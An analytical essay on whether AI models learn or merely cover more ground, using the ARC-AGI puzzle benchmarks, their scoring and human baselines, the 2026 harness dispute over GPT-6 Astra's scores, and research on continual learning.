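When Astra kept pushing an unfamiliar tap until the sink overflowed, it may have misunderstood the tap, or it may have lacked the skill to turn it. Puzzles on a coloured grid remove most of this ambiguity, because a language model can read the grid as numbers and answer in text. François Chollet's ARC puzzles, introduced alongside his formula for skill-acquisition efficiency, are the best-known test of whether a broad system can learn something new.

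If generality is a matter of coverage, as the breadth view holds, models should become able to solve unfamiliar puzzles as developers train them on more kinds of data and tasks. The learning view treats generality as a separate ability to learn, so models could become much broader and still fail puzzles that an ordinary person solves in a minute. A rising score on these puzzles supports the breadth view only if they are still unfamiliar to the models that solve them.

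### Three generations of ARC

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. In one puzzle, green lines enclose some empty areas, which are yellow in the "after" grids. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests.

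ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes. In one puzzle, a key shows small shapes, each with a different colour and number of holes. The solver has to count the holes in some larger shapes and give each one the colour of the small shape with the same number.

ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. One game, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to press keys to find out what moves, guess where it should go, discover what the guards do, and plan a route past them.

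The older puzzles supply all the evidence at once, but a player of tu93 has to decide what to find out, and every experiment uses up an action. The game waits while the player thinks, so a slow model has no disadvantage. The games rely only on concepts that people grasp early in life, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals, and contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures.

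The foundation's game designers also tried to keep the games unlike one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They wanted random play to succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on the easy opening levels. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept private 110 harder ones, whose rules overlap little with those of the public games.

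### The scoring rule and the human baseline

A player's score on a level depends on how many actions it took. If a typical successful person needs h actions and the system needs a, then

level score = (h / a)²,

with a small bonus for beating the person. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels count for more, so the score for a game with n levels is

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × S_n) / (1 + 2 + … + n),

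where S₁ is the score on the first level, and so on. A further rule stops a system from using bonuses to make up for levels it never finished.

A system can score low despite a fair amount of partial success. Suppose it matches people on the first level of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions as they do on the second and four times as many on the third, and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. Weighted by level number, these give a game score of (1 + 0.5 + 0.19) / 15, or about 11 per cent, even though the system completed 60 per cent of the levels.

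About ten members of the public tried each game once, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145, or 42 per cent, succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 12 finished another. The number h is the median for people who completed the level, so those who gave up don't affect it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. A system that scores 100 per cent is therefore well above the average person on this test.

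### Scores since 2025

In May 2025 the best models scored about 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warns that scores under 5 per cent are probably noise. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score above 90 per cent. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose in a similar way in six months.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0 | – |
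| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 0.43 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7.8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7 |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from 55 of the private games. The figure for Opus 4.6 reflects a change in the baseline soon after release. At first, h was the number of actions taken by the second-best person, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25 per cent for Opus 4.6 under that rule.

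Neither view predicted this whole history. Between 2019 and 2024, developers made language models much larger and trained them on much more text, but the models still did badly on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about coloured squares. The foundation says that models which answer without reasoning first were still bad at it in March 2026. That is strong evidence against the simplest breadth view, since these models covered far more subjects than any person yet did badly on these puzzles.

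The breakthrough came with models that produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, such as OpenAI's o3. Developers taught these models to reason well by rewarding them for correct answers to many problems, mainly in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. People who think learning is a separate ability can say that developers finally added it. Supporters of breadth can claim part of the success because this method also broadened the models' training.

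The foundation argued in its March report that reasoning models still depend on subject knowledge and exact feedback, while human reasoning does not depend on subject knowledge in this way. The claim about humans seems too strong, since few people reason well about contract law or organic chemistry without studying them. The claim about models was consistent with their scores at the time, which were under 1 per cent, but Astra's results have made it much harder to defend.

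### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same private games. The difference in harnesses stems from a dispute in July over GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of that low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after each action and kept only the moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens.

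OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One retains the private reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, summarises old parts of the record instead of deleting them. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own methods for managing the record. ARC Prize includes both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The effort setting in these results controls how much the model reasons before acting.

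| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Cost of Standard run | Cost of Provider Adapter run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Keeping the record intact evidently mattered more than reasoning longer. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's harness and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also warns against the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8, because the two models used different harnesses. With the same harness, the improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large.

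Whether a harness counts as part of the learner depends on what it contributes. In the foundation's early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of one game without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers at Duke University had built while looking at a few public games. On another game it scored zero with or without the harness. The harness apparently contained a strategy that suited only the first game, so the researchers deserve most of the credit for the higher score.

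Chollet drew roughly the same line when he replied to OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided the company reports them and the cost. Compaction meets this condition because it can summarise a conversation about tax just as it summarises a game.

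The higher score is fairer for comparing Astra with people, who could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, and it also shows a weakness in how Astra chooses what to write down. The standard harness discards a model's thoughts after every key press but keeps any notes it writes. A model that always recorded what it needed would therefore lose little, but Astra lost more than a third of its score.

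### Skill, similar puzzles or search

Astra's results look like real learning in several respects. With OpenAI's harness and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. Models that work out the rules of a game tend to finish it about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even in games they solved. Astra also invented a compact notation for each game to record the positions of objects, what each control did and the order of its next moves.

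But someone who has played a hundred maze games will also need few moves in the next one. Chollet's formula divides by both prior knowledge and experience, and counting actions measures only experience. If developers had trained Astra on thousands of games of this type, it could score well without being a fast learner.

There is good evidence that leading models had trained on puzzles like the older ARC ones before being tested on them. ARC files represent each colour by a digit. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. The foundation thinks that leading models had trained on so many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it, that they had little left to work out during the test. Such training can also help a much smaller model.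 The winner of the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 had 4 billion parameters, was trained on artificial puzzles, and scored 24 per cent at 20 cents a puzzle.

Keeping the ARC-AGI-3 games private prevents developers from training on them, but anyone can make new games in the same format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes an independent check with Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, compared with around 20 for Fable-class models, but on Witness it did about as well as Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also much smaller on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

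Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of a particular type, though no one can tell from Witness what data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out even later. Even so, a model trained on one set of games that then masters differently designed ones has generalized to some extent.

Another possible explanation is search, which means trying many possibilities until one works. The winner of the 2020 ARC competition reached about 20 per cent this way. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that the top systems of 2025 relied on a more selective version, in which they repeatedly proposed, checked and revised an answer. The older puzzles make this easy because a program can test any proposed rule on their example pairs.

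In ARC-AGI-3, testing a guess in the game uses an action, and squaring the ratio heavily penalises wasted actions. The winner of a preview competition in 2025 explored the games by predicting which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58 per cent. Astra used too few actions to have relied on blind trial and error of this kind, but it may have searched in its own reasoning, which nobody counts. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs, it built a maze solver for tu93, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. But a program can search for a route only once the rules are known, so search explains Astra's planning better than it explains how Astra discovered the rules.

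The cost gives a rough idea of how much computation those discoveries took. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, and the 62.7 per cent run about $475. ARC Prize paid people roughly $12.78 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. People finished 42 per cent of their attempts at the public games, so each finished game cost about $35, about a tenth of the cost per game in Astra's better run. The private games are harder, so the true gap is probably smaller.

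The evidence therefore supports some real learning within a game, though it is unknown how much earlier practice helped. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Learning that lasts

Astra works out the rules of a game and then loses them. A language model's output can be written as

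y = f(x; w, c),

where x is the latest input, w is the model's weights and c is its context, the record of the current session. During a game, c grows and w stays the same. When the next game begins, the harness starts a new record. After 55 games, Astra's weights are exactly what they were before the first, so a 56th game would take it just as long. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage for the same reason.

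One remedy is to save notes in a file and put them back into c later. Agno, which sells software for building such systems, claims in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that notes written by GPT-5.6 raised a smaller model, Gemini-Flash, from 37 to 96 per cent on the public games. Notes about a public game can contain its solution, so the result shows that a written memory can last, but not that it helps with a new game. Saved notes fit the breadth view well, because a file is another channel. But notes work better for some kinds of knowledge than others. When Astra learned to press a lift button, a written summary of an earlier success helped much less than the full recording.

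The other remedy is to change w, but new learning tends to overwrite old. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. It soon lost most of its ability to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it also happens in large language models.

Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta reduced forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model contains a large table of memory slots and uses only a few of them for any input. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that the model used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Ordinary training on the new facts cut the model's score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions by 89 per cent. A common method that trains a small add-on cut it by 71 per cent, and the sparse method cut it by 11 per cent. The model learned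 the new facts equally well with all three methods. That is a large improvement, but remembering facts is easier than acquiring a skill.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT, describes a model that comes closer to skill. It reads a passage, writes its own study material about it and then trains on that material. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing material that leads to better answers. Without the passage in view, the model answered 47 per cent of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. In another test, on a small set of easy ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model chose how to train itself on each puzzle's examples. It succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent before it had learned how to choose and zero when it only saw the examples in its prompt. But the passage-reading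 model gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues move what a model learns from its prompt into its weights. They give the model a demonstration in its prompt, which usually makes it better at the task, then train the same model to respond that way without the demonstration. The model learned several skills in succession and forgot much less than it did with ordinary training on the same demonstrations. The method works only if the model can already learn from the demonstration in its prompt, so it makes the learning last but doesn't improve the model's ability to learn.

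None of these experiments involved a model that explored an unfamiliar world and retained what it learned. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one agent that apparently does this. Its weights carry over from game to game, and it scored 63.1 per cent. However, its developer reported the score, and it comes from the public games, on which ARC Prize can get 100 per cent by replaying human moves.

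### A test with a delay

In a better test, an independent group would design families of games after developers had fixed a model's starting weights. The games in each family would share a hidden rule. People and machines would play a few games from half of the families, with the same instructions and the same number of actions. People could keep their memories of these games, and machines could keep files or changes to their weights.

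A week later, they would play new games from every family. If a player needs a₁ actions in families it has never met and a₂ in those it has practised, then

saving = 1 − a₂ / a₁.

A player who needs 80 actions in a new family and 40 in a practised one has a saving of 0.5. The designers would have to match the families for difficulty and swap which half each group of players practised. They would also repeat some older tests to find out whether learning the new skill had made a machine forget something else.

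A person and a language model can't be given the same past, so equal practice in the test wouldn't make their prior knowledge equal. The testers could estimate how much this matters by first training copies of one model on different numbers of games. If the extra games helped only in families that resembled them, familiarity would be the likely explanation. If they also reduced the number of actions needed in families unlike any of them, broader training would have produced a better learner, as the breadth view predicts.

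The saving would test whether lasting learning is a separate ability. If a broad model with a file of notes saved as many actions as people do, lasting learning would need only another channel. If the model saved almost none until developers changed how it updates its weights, lasting learning would be a separate ability, even if the model needed few actions on the first day.
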